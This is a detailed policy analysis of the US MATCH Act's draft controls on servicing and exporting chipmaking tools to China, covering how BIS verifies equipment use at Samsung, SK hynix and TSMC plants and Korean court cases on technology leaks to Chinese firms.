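| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years | After five years |

The expiry dates alone make the House and Senate versions considerably different, though ChinaTalk calls them identical in substance. ChinaTalk argues that the bill would write the controls into law so that no president could easily trade them away, but the House drafts would do that for only five years.

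A reporting requirement makes the servicing policy unclear in the last two drafts. Officials must certify to Congress that exports to the covered fabs face a presumption of denial and that servicing applications "are reviewed under the same standard". That standard could be the presumption of denial, which would bring back much of what the substitute had removed. The phrase could also mean only that the United States and its allies apply the same standard.

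The longer deadline also falls after the due date of the first report, which must certify that US or allied licensing requirements are in place. If the June text became law on December 31, 2026, the report would be due after 180 days, on June 29, 2027. Allies would have until August 28, two months later, or until October 27 with the full extension. The drafters probably carried the report date over from the original bill, whose 150-day deadline fell before the report.

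The delay would also give Chinese fabs time to stock up. Under the drafts, officials must report what they have done to prevent stockpiling if they want to extend the deadline. No such condition applies to the first 240 days, which may be long enough to buy a year's supply of spare parts.

The June draft lets officials choose how to extend US control over allied companies. They could remove exemptions for allied equipment, restrict how foreign toolmakers use American components, or "clarify" General Prohibition 10. The last option suits smuggled machines better than lawfully sold ones, because the prohibition concerns items connected with a violation. BIS would probably need a new rule specifically on servicing to cover a machine that ASML sold to a Chinese fab with permission in 2020.

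The draft would also widen US jurisdiction to cover foreign-made items that contain any controlled US content, or a chip presumed to have been designed or made with US technology. Almost any modern chipmaking machine would meet one of those conditions. ChinaTalk asks whether Gigaphoton, a Japanese laser supplier, could keep delivering to a Chinese fab after ASML had to leave. Under the June text, if Japan had not adopted the controls, no one could deliver a laser that met either condition to a covered fab.

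### The exclusion for existing allied-owned fabs

All four drafts include provisions meant to protect plants like those in Xi'an, Wuxi, Dalian and Nanjing. The June text exempts a fab from the stricter layer of controls if it existed when the law took effect and "remains owned and operated by" a company that, like its ultimate parent, is headquartered outside any country of concern. The definition of the countrywide controls contains a similar exclusion.

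This version of the headquarters test requires both the company and its ultimate parent to be based elsewhere. As with the 2022 rule, the plants fail the test if "company" means the local subsidiary. Officials would probably look at the parent companies instead, since under the stricter reading the exclusion would apply to almost no plants. The Senate bill has a similar flaw, because it covers advanced fabs whose owner or operator is headquartered in a country of concern, even if the ultimate parent is not. Adding "directly or through subsidiaries" to the exclusion would remove the ambiguity.

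The exclusion also does not permit a plant to import anything. The Xi'an plant would still need its annual license under the existing rules, and BIS could still refuse machines for an upgrade.

If Samsung built a third fab in Xi'an after enactment, it would not have "existed" on the relevant date unless officials treated the whole site as one facility, a term the drafts do not define. Under the House texts, the new fab would immediately face the countrywide controls on listed machines, and it would face the stricter layer once it began producing advanced chips. Under the Senate bill, it would still face the countrywide controls, but Samsung's ownership would keep it out of the stricter layer, assuming officials looked past the subsidiary to its parent company. Ordinary parts could then go there under existing rules. In practice, either version would make it very hard to equip a new advanced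 fab in China.

The second building at Dalian already holds some machines, so SK hynix has a good case that it is an existing manufacturing facility. The bill's exclusion sets no limit on capacity or technology, so a plant could fill all its empty space and move to newer chips without losing its protection, though it would need BIS licenses to do so. On this point the bill is looser than BIS's stated policy against expansion.

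The word "remains" means that the protection ends if a Chinese company takes over the plant. An outside company must both own and operate the plant, so leasing it to a Chinese operator would also end the protection. Selling it to another allied company would not. The text does not specify how large a stake a Chinese investor could hold before the plant stopped being foreign-owned.

Restricting servicing would matter most after a plant is sold. The buyer would already have a working fab full of advanced machines, so blocking new exports would not take them away, but refusing repairs would gradually reduce what the buyer could do with them. BIS also has some power before the sale, because transferring US-controlled machines within China can require its permission.

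The stricter layer requires a license for servicing only at covered fabs, so it would not apply to an excluded plant. But the countrywide controls also require a license to service listed machines anywhere in China, and their exclusion mentions only "exports". Under US law, a shipment between two foreign countries is a reexport, not an export. Read literally, the exclusion would let a machine go from California to Wuxi free of the new controls, while a machine from the Netherlands would face a presumption of denial. Routine servicing of either machine would still require a license.

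The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, since they excluded these plants from the stricter layer and nothing suggests they wanted to favor American machines in this way. Officials could reasonably read "exports" as shorthand for the whole list of controlled activities, but a toolmaker's lawyers might hesitate to rely on that reading. Read literally, the wording would have been more damaging in April, when the original House and Senate bills paired it with a policy of denying servicing licenses. Naming servicing, reexports and transfers in the exclusion would remove the doubt.

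The April bills also extended the stricter layer of controls to any company with a joint venture, joint development agreement or similar arrangement with certain Chinese firms, including toolmakers. The exclusion for existing plants did not apply to companies covered in this way, so a Korean chipmaker that agreed to develop a machine with one of these toolmakers could have brought its own fabs under the controls. The June text omits this provision.

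### The sponsors' case and the Dutch objections

In the April bill, Baumgartner and the other sponsors argued that US adversaries were exploiting gaps in the controls and that Chinese toolmakers should not benefit from American or allied technology. Ricketts says keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to hold back its domestic chip industry, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a roundup of foreign press reports. The same reasoning supports restricting service, because if a machine cannot go to YMTC on the grounds that it would help make advanced chips, repairing the same model for YMTC would help too.

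The bill's supporters also appeal to fairness, because American toolmakers have given up work that ASML and Tokyo Electron still do. ChinaTalk puts servicing in China at as much as 25 percent of an allied company's income. The share of ASML's revenue must be lower, because all its sales to Chinese customers, including new machines, make up only about a fifth of the total, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The complaint about unequal treatment is still sound.

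The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The government says the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export. Dutch members of parliament have backed this position, and some want protection at the European level, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), which cites the trade publication Digitimes. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation.

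ASML argues that the bill would backfire by speeding up the development of Chinese machines. This is plausible for etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are already close to competitive and chipmakers that feared losing support would have good reason to buy from them. The argument is weaker for lithography, because China has strong reasons to develop its own machines whether or not Congress acts, and its advanced fabs could lose years of production under a servicing ban before those machines were ready.

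The proposed controls put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). JPMorgan estimated that they could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to 葉. That is half of China's current share of ASML's business, so the bank apparently expects ASML to keep much of its Chinese business.

The threat of losing American components would give ASML strong reasons to comply with the bill, even if the Dutch government objected. Without those components, all of ASML's sales would be at risk, whereas by complying it would lose at most its business in China.

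Allied governments can resist, though. In 1982 President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk, which recounts the episode, argues that the bill differs because the United States has been negotiating chip controls with its allies for years and because the bill threatens the allies' commercial interests more than their security. That distinction is fair, but a policy on servicing needs continuing help from allied governments, which know far more than BIS about where their companies' engineers go, and a resentful government may not provide much.

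### Worries and possible gains in South Korea

Samsung and SK hynix could find it harder to expand or change processes at their Chinese plants, and much depends on the exception for existing fabs, according to *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026). The June text would leave most of those decisions to BIS, which makes them now. Its clearest new restriction is that the companies could hardly add another building. The unclear wording on servicing is a more immediate concern, because a delayed repair affects production within days.

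The bill could also hurt the Korean plants indirectly. ASML and Tokyo Electron have offices across China whose engineers and stocks of parts can serve both Chinese and foreign customers. If the bill took away their largest Chinese customers, they might shrink that network, and the Korean plants would then pay more or wait longer for repairs. Former service engineers might also go to work for Chinese fabs, which would make experienced staff harder to find.

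However, 고 reports that the bill could help the Korean companies keep their strong position in the memory market by slowing technical progress and expansion at CXMT and YMTC. In NAND, they would benefit only if the ban seriously harmed YMTC, which has already operated for years without American engineers. CXMT may be more vulnerable because DRAM relies more on fine lithography equipment, which China would find hardest to maintain or replace.

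### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act in the spring, but there is no sign that the full House has voted on it as a separate bill. The House passed the defense bill, H.R. 8800, on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Baumgartner had offered the June amendment for that bill, but many amendments never receive a vote, and it is unclear whether the House adopted this one. In late November, 快科技 still described attaching the MATCH Act to the defense bill as a plan. The June text is therefore the latest known House draft, but there is no firm evidence that the House passed it.

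*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the House defense bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. Negotiators have to produce a single text, and it is uncertain which MATCH draft they would start from. 葉, writing on December 5, gives the allies' deadline as 150 days, as in the Senate bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed including several measures on advanced chip sales to China in the defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). It is unclear from the report whether the MATCH Act, which concerns machines, is among them.

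Dutch ministers had made two trips to Washington about the bill by late June, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In December, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma cut short an official visit to Qatar to lobby against the bill again in the US, where he planned to hold talks on December 9 and 10 (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*).

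By December 8 the MATCH Act looked less likely to pass in 2026. Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego said it was too broad and, if Congress could not amend it in time, might be left out of the defense bill, IO+ reported. He still expected enough support for further limits on chip technology. If the act does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

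## Checking that equipment is used where and how it was approved

Whatever Congress decides about future controls, BIS also needs to track the location and use of the machines it has already allowed into the Korean and Taiwanese plants. An owner could break the terms of an approval by moving a machine to another site, or by keeping it in place and using it for work that BIS did not approve. Inspectors can discover a move by counting machines, but unapproved use is harder to detect because the machine is still at its approved site.

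### The checks that came with VEU status

Until the end of 2025, the VEU rules set most of the plants' duties and left nearly all the information with the companies. The example is again the etching machine that a Californian toolmaker sells to Samsung's Xi'an plant.

The toolmaker keeps the certification it obtained from Samsung before its first shipment. If Samsung later misused the machine, the certification would be evidence that Samsung had known the conditions. It provides no information about the machine itself, and it may be years old.

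Comparing the toolmaker's written shipment notices with the plant's delivery records could reveal a machine that left the supplier but never arrived. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not automatically receive copies of the notices, and they do not cover what happens after delivery. The bureau's *Revisions to Authorization Validated End-User Provisions* (2012) introduced the notices so that plants would know which conditions applied to which goods. BIS had first proposed a seven-day deadline and a statement of quantities, but it left both out of the final rule.

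Both companies keep records. Under BIS's guidance, the plant should record the location, quantity, value and ECCN of what it receives, along with its "disposition", meaning whether the plant has used it up, sold it or still has it. Someone checking these records could find a machine that the plant cannot account for, but the plant writes them itself. The records are also less exact for small items, because BIS's 2012 rule allows a plant not to distinguish identical parts that arrived under different permissions, as long as it tracks the totals by a standard method such as first in, first out. That is reasonable for parts such as valves, but it means that nobody can trace an individual part.

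Reexporters must send BIS annual reports by February 15 covering the previous calendar year. Section 748.15 requires the reports to list each recipient's name and address and the quantity, value and ECCN of the goods. A report could show that a plant was receiving far more etching machines than its lines needed, but a machine sent from Korea in early January could go unreported for more than 13 months. The reports cover only reexports, so they would not include a machine moved between two approved sites inside China. They also exclude direct exports from the United States, although BIS receives data on those from US export declarations. The last reports on the allied-owned plants, covering 2025, were due in February 2026.

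BIS can ask suppliers and plants for their records and compare them. In 2008, a Commerce official told GAO that the department reviewed every VEU twice a year, using company reports, public data and intelligence. After a VEU received its first shipment, the department also did a second review every six months that added export data. These reviews can catch records that contradict each other, such as a supplier's count of 12 machines and a plant's count of 11, but they would miss a false record that matched everything else.

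Officials can see the machine only during an on-site review. The End-User Review Committee decides whether to hold one after looking at the results of the paper reviews, so a plant whose paperwork raises no concerns might never be visited. Officials who did visit could find that a machine was missing or on the wrong production line. But they would see the plant on only one day, and would need considerable expertise to tell which generation of chip a running machine was making.

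### GAO's review of 2008

GAO examined these arrangements between October 2007 and September 2008, when the program was new. Its staff analyzed licensing data and interviewed officials from four departments in Washington. In Beijing and Shanghai, they met with China's commerce ministry and visited SMIC, Hua Hong NEC and Applied Materials' Chinese unit, the three VEUs cleared for chipmaking equipment. GAO reviewed the inspection system but did not trace individual machines, so its findings do not show whether any company had misused its equipment.

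The main problem was access. In October 2007, the month BIS approved the first VEUs, the Chinese ministry announced that organizations in China could not host foreign officials for export control investigations without its permission. The companies had promised US officials access that they could no longer grant on their own.

Commerce relied instead on the End Use Visit Understanding, a classified agreement the two governments had signed in 2004. The agreement allowed more American checks than before, when China had tightly restricted their number and scope. It depends on End-User Statements, in which the ministry identifies the importer, the user, the goods and their purpose. VEU shipments did not need these statements, so in April 2008 Commerce asked the five companies to obtain them voluntarily. One company told GAO that some of its suppliers preferred to keep using their existing licenses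 to avoid the trouble.

Commerce requested one on-site review under the 2004 terms, but the two governments postponed it while they negotiated an agreement specific to VEUs. Commerce also lacked a procedure for such reviews, and the other departments had not cleared its draft rules for selecting plants. Its export control officer in Beijing told GAO it was unclear how a review would work. The committee had not visited any of the first five companies before approving them, because its members already knew the companies from their licensing history.

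Commerce replied that GAO's basic premise was wrong because the 2004 agreement covered all export control inspections in China, and it offered to let GAO read the classified text. It also said that general procedures for end-use checks already existed and that officials had to tailor detailed guidance to each company. GAO revised its report to acknowledge the 2004 agreement but kept its recommendation to suspend the program. Commerce may have been right about its legal access, but the one review it had requested had still not taken place, which is better evidence of how access worked in practice.

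That December, Export Law Blog repeated a *Washington Times* report that Commerce might end the program before President Bush left office. Instead, the United States and China reached a classified agreement on VEU reviews in January 2009, and Commerce announced that the program was fully operational. Commerce officials later told GAO that they had begun the reviews. BIS's guidance mentions visits to VEU sites between 2007 and 2010, but not how many there were or what officials found.

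### End-use checks today

Now that the four plants depend on licenses, official visits are presumably ordinary end-use checks under the 2004 agreement. Specialists in the United States choose which shipments to check by studying shipping records, licenses and intelligence. They pass each case to an export control officer, a BIS official posted abroad, who visits the user to confirm that the goods are there and are being used for the approved purpose. The officer may inspect the goods or records of what happened to them. The specialist then proposes rating the check favorable, unfavorable or, if the officer could not complete it, unverified. After an unfavorable or unverified result, BIS should add the company to an internal watch list. An unfavorable result should also lead to an investigation.

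The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has very few export control officers for this work. According to a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, it had 11 abroad as of 2025, some responsible for several countries. BIS had officers in Beijing and Hong Kong in 2008, but the bill's findings do not specify how many of the 11 work in China. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment. Export control officers carried out about 88 percent. If there were 11 of them all year, each completed an average of nearly 150 checks, or about three a week, which leaves little time to study a plant with hundreds of complicated machines.

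The annual report does not give a separate figure for China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) has the newest one, a count of the post-shipment checks that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment checks approved | Checks per 100,000 exports |
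|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 4.1 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 3.1 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 12.5 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 9.7 |

Over the five years, BIS approved one check for roughly every 14,600 exports. The rate for chipmaking machines may be much higher, because the export total includes ordinary goods that nobody would inspect. There is no public figure for how many of these checks were at allied-owned fabs.

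Of the 642 approved checks in the table, the auditors found 99 still open. In 23 of those, involving goods worth about $1.75 million, no visit had taken place. In most of the other 76, an officer had made the visit but the specialist had not yet rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS's guidance allows ten days for this after a favorable visit and five after any other. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years.

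Because of some of these delays, BIS had not put Chinese companies with poor results on its watch list in 13 cases, and had not opened an investigation in five. A supervisor partly blamed the case-tracking software, which cannot alert anyone to an overdue check. Managers had to open each file to see its status, and they learned of the backlog only from the auditors.

In its reply of May 2026, BIS rejected the finding that its enforcement in China was inadequate, because the audit had covered only one of its tools. It accepted both recommendations, for routine monitoring of open checks and regular reports to the head of enforcement. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) had found related weaknesses that month in an audit of controls on Russia and Belarus. BIS had no detailed procedures for end-use checks, and some evidence from inspections had never reached supervisors.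 Eighteen years earlier, GAO had complained that BIS lacked procedures for VEU visits.

GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, but that the agency had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. BIS says it is adding many more enforcement staff in 2026.

### When the Chinese government blocks a visit

Officers still depend on the Chinese commerce ministry to let them in. On October 7, 2022, the day the chip equipment controls took effect, BIS announced a policy for companies whose governments prevent checks. If a check hasn't happened within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS generally starts to place the company on the Unverified List, a public register of foreign firms whose reliability it could not confirm. After 60 more days without a check, BIS moves the company to the Entity List.

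BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List that day, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. For companies already on the list, the second 60 days began immediately. BIS later removed 27 firms from the list after verifying them, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* reports. Nine Russian companies were the first to be moved to the Entity List under the policy, according to LexBlog.

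The number of approved checks in China and Hong Kong almost quadrupled in fiscal year 2023, which began six days before the announcement. This suggests that the threat persuaded Beijing to cooperate, although BIS may also have requested more checks because it had just imposed much wider controls.

The policy would be awkward to use at an allied-owned fab. If the ministry kept inspectors out of Xi'an, BIS would be threatening Samsung's subsidiary over something Samsung could not control, and an Entity Listing would cut off a plant Washington wants to keep running. Beijing might count on BIS to hesitate. But China would also lose if a large employer and supplier of memory chips could no longer get parts. BIS can take the milder step of withholding these plants' next annual license until inspectors have been inside.

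### What a sample of machines can show

Once inside, officials have to decide how many machines to check. As an illustration, suppose that a plant should have 200 machines and has secretly moved two of them elsewhere. Inspectors choose 40 serial numbers at random and ask to see those machines. The chance that the first missing machine is not among the 40 is 160 out of 200. If it is not, the chance that the second is not there either is 159 out of 199. The chance of missing both is therefore:

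(160 ÷ 200) × (159 ÷ 199) = 0.64

If the inspectors check a fifth of the machines, they find a gap about 36 percent of the time. To find one 95 percent of the time, they would have to check 155 machines, which is almost as much work as checking them all.

Sampling is much more likely to detect large diversions. If the plant had moved ten machines instead of two, a check of 40 would find at least one missing about 90 percent of the time. Repeated visits also help. Three yearly visits, each with a new random sample of 40, would have about a 74 percent chance of detecting the two-machine diversion, provided the machines stayed missing.

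The calculation assumes that the plant cannot influence the sample. If managers chose which machines to show, the visit would prove very little. Inspectors with good intelligence could choose better than at random, and BIS does select its checks by risk. A machine may also be missing for an innocent reason, for example because the plant scrapped it or moved it with permission, so inspectors would still need to check the records.

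### Inventories, service logs and telemetry

Officials could get more reliable evidence from a full inventory by serial number, the toolmakers' service logs, or telemetry, which is the data that machines record about their own operation. The VEU rules required plants to track what they received but did not require them to give service logs or telemetry to BIS.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Machine moved to another site | Machine in place but making newer chips |
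|---|---|---|---|
| Full serial-number inventory | The plant, with officials confirming it | Reveals any gap on the day of the count | Reveals nothing |
| Service logs | The toolmaker | Likely to reveal it if the new site asks the toolmaker for help | May reveal it if the change needs new parts or settings |
| Telemetry | The plant, and the toolmaker if it has a connection | The data stop or show a new location | Could reveal it through changes in how the machine runs |

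An inventory is the simplest of these and gives officials a baseline for later years. If a plant begins with 200 machines, receives 12 and removes 8 with permission, inspectors should find 204. They would have to read the serial numbers on the machines, since a list from the plant's own database would only repeat its records. Spare parts are less suited to an inventory because the plant uses them up, but it could keep worn-out parts of the most sensitive types for officials to count.

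Service logs are useful because someone other than the plant writes them. An engineer who replaces a part normally notes the machine's serial number, its location, the date and the fault. If a machine registered in Xi'an turned up in a repair request from another city, the toolmaker would know before any inspector did. Unusual orders can also be informative, for example if a plant that has reported only 20 machines buys wear parts for 30. But a company that had diverted a machine would probably avoid the original toolmaker and hire an independent engineer. The toolmaker also has a commercial reason not to report a good customer, unless the license or the law requires it to.

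Telemetry comes closest to showing how a plant uses a machine. It can include running time, the number of wafers processed and the recipe, which is the sequence of settings for each step. A recipe for deeper holes could indicate that a NAND plant was adding layers. Chipmakers guard their recipes and often keep their machines off outside networks, so they would resist sending this information to a toolmaker that also serves their rivals, let alone to a government. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also bars organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval.

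The data can also be ambiguous, because a machine that stops transmitting may have moved, broken down or lost its connection. A more acceptable arrangement might limit telemetry to a serial number, location and wafer count, and leave the recipes inside the plant. That would help officials detect moved machines and rising output, but not a change of chip generation. To detect that, they could buy the plant's chips and count the layers.

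BIS would learn the most by combining a full inventory with service logs. The inventory would establish which machines the plant has, and between visits the logs would show whether the toolmaker was still finding them there.

### Whether annual licenses improve verification

In its annual report, BIS says that with licenses now required, "the capacity and technology level of the fabs are controlled". The licenses let BIS decide in advance what it will allow into a plant, but this does not ensure that the plant then uses the goods as approved. The public descriptions of the licenses do not mention any new form of inspection.

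The yearly lists should still make inspections more useful, because officials can compare what they find in the plant with one approved list. If the license allowed 12 etching machines and the plant has installed 14 new ones, officials can ask about the extra two.

A list for 2026 covers only that year's goods. Most of the machines in Xi'an, Wuxi, Dalian and Nanjing arrived earlier, under VEU status, temporary waivers or older licenses. Without a baseline inventory, an inspector could account for every machine on the 2026 list and not notice that an older one was missing. BIS could make a complete inventory a condition of the next renewal.

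Licensing may make access somewhat easier, because ordinary licenses for expensive machines require the End-User Statements that the 2004 agreement relies on. It is unclear whether the annual licenses require them too. The licenses may also require a check after delivery. Of the 1,466 licenses for chipmaking equipment and materials that Commerce approved for China between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, 903 did. Commerce would not let GAO publish how many of those checks took place.

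So far, annual licenses have mainly improved BIS's knowledge of what companies plan to ship. They would improve verification if BIS tied renewal to inventories and visits and had the staff to carry them out.

### The enforcement record

There appears to be no public penalty against Samsung, SK hynix or TSMC over the use of equipment at their Chinese plants. None of the landmark cases that BIS describes in its annual report concerns an allied-owned fab. When BIS introduced shipment notices in 2012, it said it was not responding to violations by any VEU.

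This is only weak evidence that the plants have followed the rules. BIS makes few visits and does not publish results by company. It sent 455 warning letters in fiscal year 2025, but its report does not name the recipients. The owners have good reason to comply, since they could lose the licenses their plants depend on after a serious violation. That risk matters most in decisions by senior management, and less to an employee or contractor who sells a part privately.

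BIS's largest recent penalty in the chip industry was against a supplier, Applied Materials, which agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. BIS described this as the legal maximum. The maximum for large transactions is twice their value, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*, so the shipments were worth about $126 million. The case gives toolmakers a strong reason to check where their machines are going, but it did not involve an approved customer later misusing equipment.

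BIS is generally punishing violations more heavily. It imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. The think tank CSIS notes in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) that government training and outreach for companies slowed over the same period.

Congress may not learn much more about the allied-owned plants. A 2025 law requires BIS to report to it each year on end-use checks, but the requirement concerns companies on the Entity List and the Military End User List, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). The four Korean and Taiwanese plants are on neither list, so BIS would not have to say in that report whether it had visited them.

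## Judging whether the plants leak capability to Chinese firms

Leakage here means any route by which an allied-owned fab raises the chipmaking capability of Chinese firms, so both the fab's machines and what its engineers take with them when they leave for a Chinese competitor matter. Inspectors can count the machines, but they learn little from the count about what the engineers take.

Officials making a licensing decision need to know whether a Chinese firm obtained something from Samsung or SK hynix, and whether the leak would have happened if the Korean company had no plant in China. Both companies do most of their research in South Korea, and BIS cannot stop a leak there by refusing machines to a plant in Xi'an.

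| Route | How it helps a Chinese firm | Does it need an allied-owned fab in China? |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted machines | The firm gets a machine it could not buy | No, but a fab in China removes the need to cross a border |
| Resale of used machines | The firm buys machines that an upgrade has replaced | No, dealers can also bring them from Korea |
| Staff who change employer | Engineers bring their skills and experience | Not for Korean staff, but usually for local staff |
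| Stolen process recipes | The firm skips years of trial and error | No, the headquarters holds the same recipes |
| Local suppliers who learn from the fab | The fab tests their products and reports the faults | Mostly yes |
| Sale of a whole plant | The buyer gets working lines and trained staff at once | Yes |
| Chips sold to Chinese buyers | Rivals can take the chips apart, but learn little | No |

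Korean courts have heard several cases about stolen recipes and about staff who changed employers. There is much less public evidence on the other routes.

### Machines, plants and chips

No public case involves a machine diverted from one of the four plants. Diversion would be a poor way to equip a fab, since a NAND line needs dozens of etching machines that behave alike. The original toolmaker also would not knowingly service a stolen machine. A single machine is more useful to a Chinese toolmaker, whose engineers could take it apart and copy it.

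Used machines are a bigger concern because the upgrades at Xi'an and Dalian free up so many of them. When a line moves from 128 layers to 286, the etchers it no longer needs still work well for 128-layer chips. The owner needs permission from BIS to sell US-controlled machines to a Chinese chipmaker, and both owners seem to have been careful. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that both companies had stopped selling used machines after the 2022 controls and were storing them in warehouses. SK hynix reportedly shipped aging tools back to Korea in 2025. But neither company publishes what happens to each machine it replaces, and a dealer could still send one from Korea to China illegally.

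Selling a whole plant to a Chinese company would transfer more capability than any other route. So far no Chinese company has bought any of the four plants. Only Dalian has changed hands, from Intel to SK hynix. BIS's control over transfers inside China might not stop a Chinese company from buying the shares of the local subsidiary, because the machines would stay with the same legal entity and its lawyers could argue that nothing had been transferred. BIS could prevent that argument by adding a condition to each annual license that any change of ownership needs its approval.

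Chips sold to Chinese buyers add to China's computing power but do little for its chipmaking. A rival can cut a chip open and study its structure, but it would still have to work out most of the steps used to make it, and it could buy the same chip from Korea anyway. Samsung and SK hynix still had just over half of China's NAND market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Omdia, and YMTC competed with them for many of those sales.

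### The planned copy of the Xi'an plant

In June 2023, prosecutors in Suwon, South Korea, charged Choi Jinseog, a former executive at Samsung and SK hynix, over an alleged plan to copy Samsung's Xi'an fab on a site 1.5 km away. Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Executive for Replicating Samsung Electronics' Semiconductor Factory in China* reports that the charges include violating the Industrial Technology Protection Act, which restricts the transfer abroad of technology South Korea designates as "national core technology". Prosecutors also charged six alleged accomplices.

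Reuters reviewed the indictment and described it in *Indictment details plan to steal Samsung secrets*, carried by iTnews Asia. Choi's consultancy, Jin Semiconductor, won a contract in about August 2018 to help the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn set up a chip plant in China. The plant was to make 100,000 wafers of 20nm DRAM a month. Prosecutors allege that Choi hired many people from Samsung and its affiliates and illegally obtained data on cleanroom conditions, blueprints and floor layouts.

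The indictment traces the cleanroom data to an employee of Samoo Architects & Engineers, a Korean contractor that worked on the Xi'an plant in 2012. It traces the blueprints to an employee of HanmiGlobal, which supervised construction. Prosecutors had not established how Choi's company got the floor layout. They charged the HanmiGlobal employee but not the one from Samoo, and the indictment does not accuse either contractor or Foxconn of wrongdoing.

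Choi denied all the charges. His lawyer said the material had nothing to do with designing or making chips, that cleanrooms follow public engineering standards, and that experts could work out the layout from a satellite picture. Lee Jong-hwan, a professor of chip engineering at Sangmyung University, thought the information was more useful than the lawyer claimed, because cleanroom conditions and layout strongly affect how many chips work, but accepted that some of the data might not be sensitive.

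Foxconn pulled out after about a year, and the plant was never built. A second company Choi had founded in Chengdu, with about 460 billion won in capital, made prototypes but reportedly failed at mass production. No verdict in the Xi'an case appears to have been published.

The drawings were of an allied-owned fab in China, but the sources that prosecutors identified worked for Korean contractors. If Samsung had built the same plant in Korea, its contractors would have held similar drawings. The material would also have been of limited use, since Xi'an makes NAND and Choi's plant was to make DRAM. It could help with building a cleanroom but would not show how to make the chips.

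The choice of site is better evidence that a fab's location matters. A company that sets up 1.5 km from Samsung can recruit Samsung's local workers and use suppliers that already serve an advanced fab. It would not have those advantages in Xi'an if Samsung had stayed in Korea.

### Samsung's DRAM recipe at CXMT

The best-documented theft benefited CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, based in Hefei. It involved a process recipe plan, which lists the steps in making a chip in order, with the machine and conditions for each. The plan described Samsung's 18nm DRAM process, which had cost 1.6 trillion won to develop. Samsung completed the process in 2016, becoming the first company to develop DRAM at 18nm.

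CXMT's own first recipe was poor, according to *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), a Korean report on the court cases. CXMT then hired Park, a Samsung process engineer who had copied process information by hand onto 12 notebook pages in September 2016, before leaving Samsung. After he arrived, CXMT quickly completed a 615-step recipe and hardly changed the order of the steps afterward. In 2018, it ordered about 1.5 trillion won's worth of machines at once.

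Prosecutors brought their first case against Kim, a former Samsung department head who had led DRAM development at CXMT. A court sentenced Kim to seven years in prison, which an appeal court reduced to six. In February 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back, ruling that passing secrets to an accomplice is a separate crime from using them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Gang That Leaked Core Semiconductor Technology to China... Supreme Court Orders Retrial*. Prosecutors then asked for 20 years. On April 23 the Seoul High Court sentenced Kim to six years and four months in prison, with a fine of 200 million won, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China'*.

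Kim's case also covered the theft of a machine design. In 2022 Kim organized a project to build deposition equipment at a new toolmaker in Shanghai, with CXMT as the intended customer. Employees of the Korean toolmaker Eugene Technology printed 1,120 of the company's drawings without permission, according to Biz Hankook's *State secrets stacked away on a server bound for China*. The group shared its material through a server in South Korea so that nobody had to carry it through airport security. An insider at the Shanghai company later gave the data to prosecutors. One former Eugene employee received two years and six months in prison, and the High Court added three months to the sentence in April 2026.

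Jeon, another former Samsung manager, received a seven-year sentence on April 22, 2026, for violating the Industrial Technology Protection Act. He denied the charges throughout the trial but admitted during his appeal that CXMT had used Samsung's process. He told the court he was "100 percent" certain of this, partly because no company would order a whole line of machines at once unless it knew its recipe would work.

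Jeon planned equipment purchases, so this was an inference. A defendant hoping for a shorter sentence also has a reason to confess. But investigators had found photographs of Samsung's recipe on a seized server, so the evidence of theft does not depend on Jeon's testimony.

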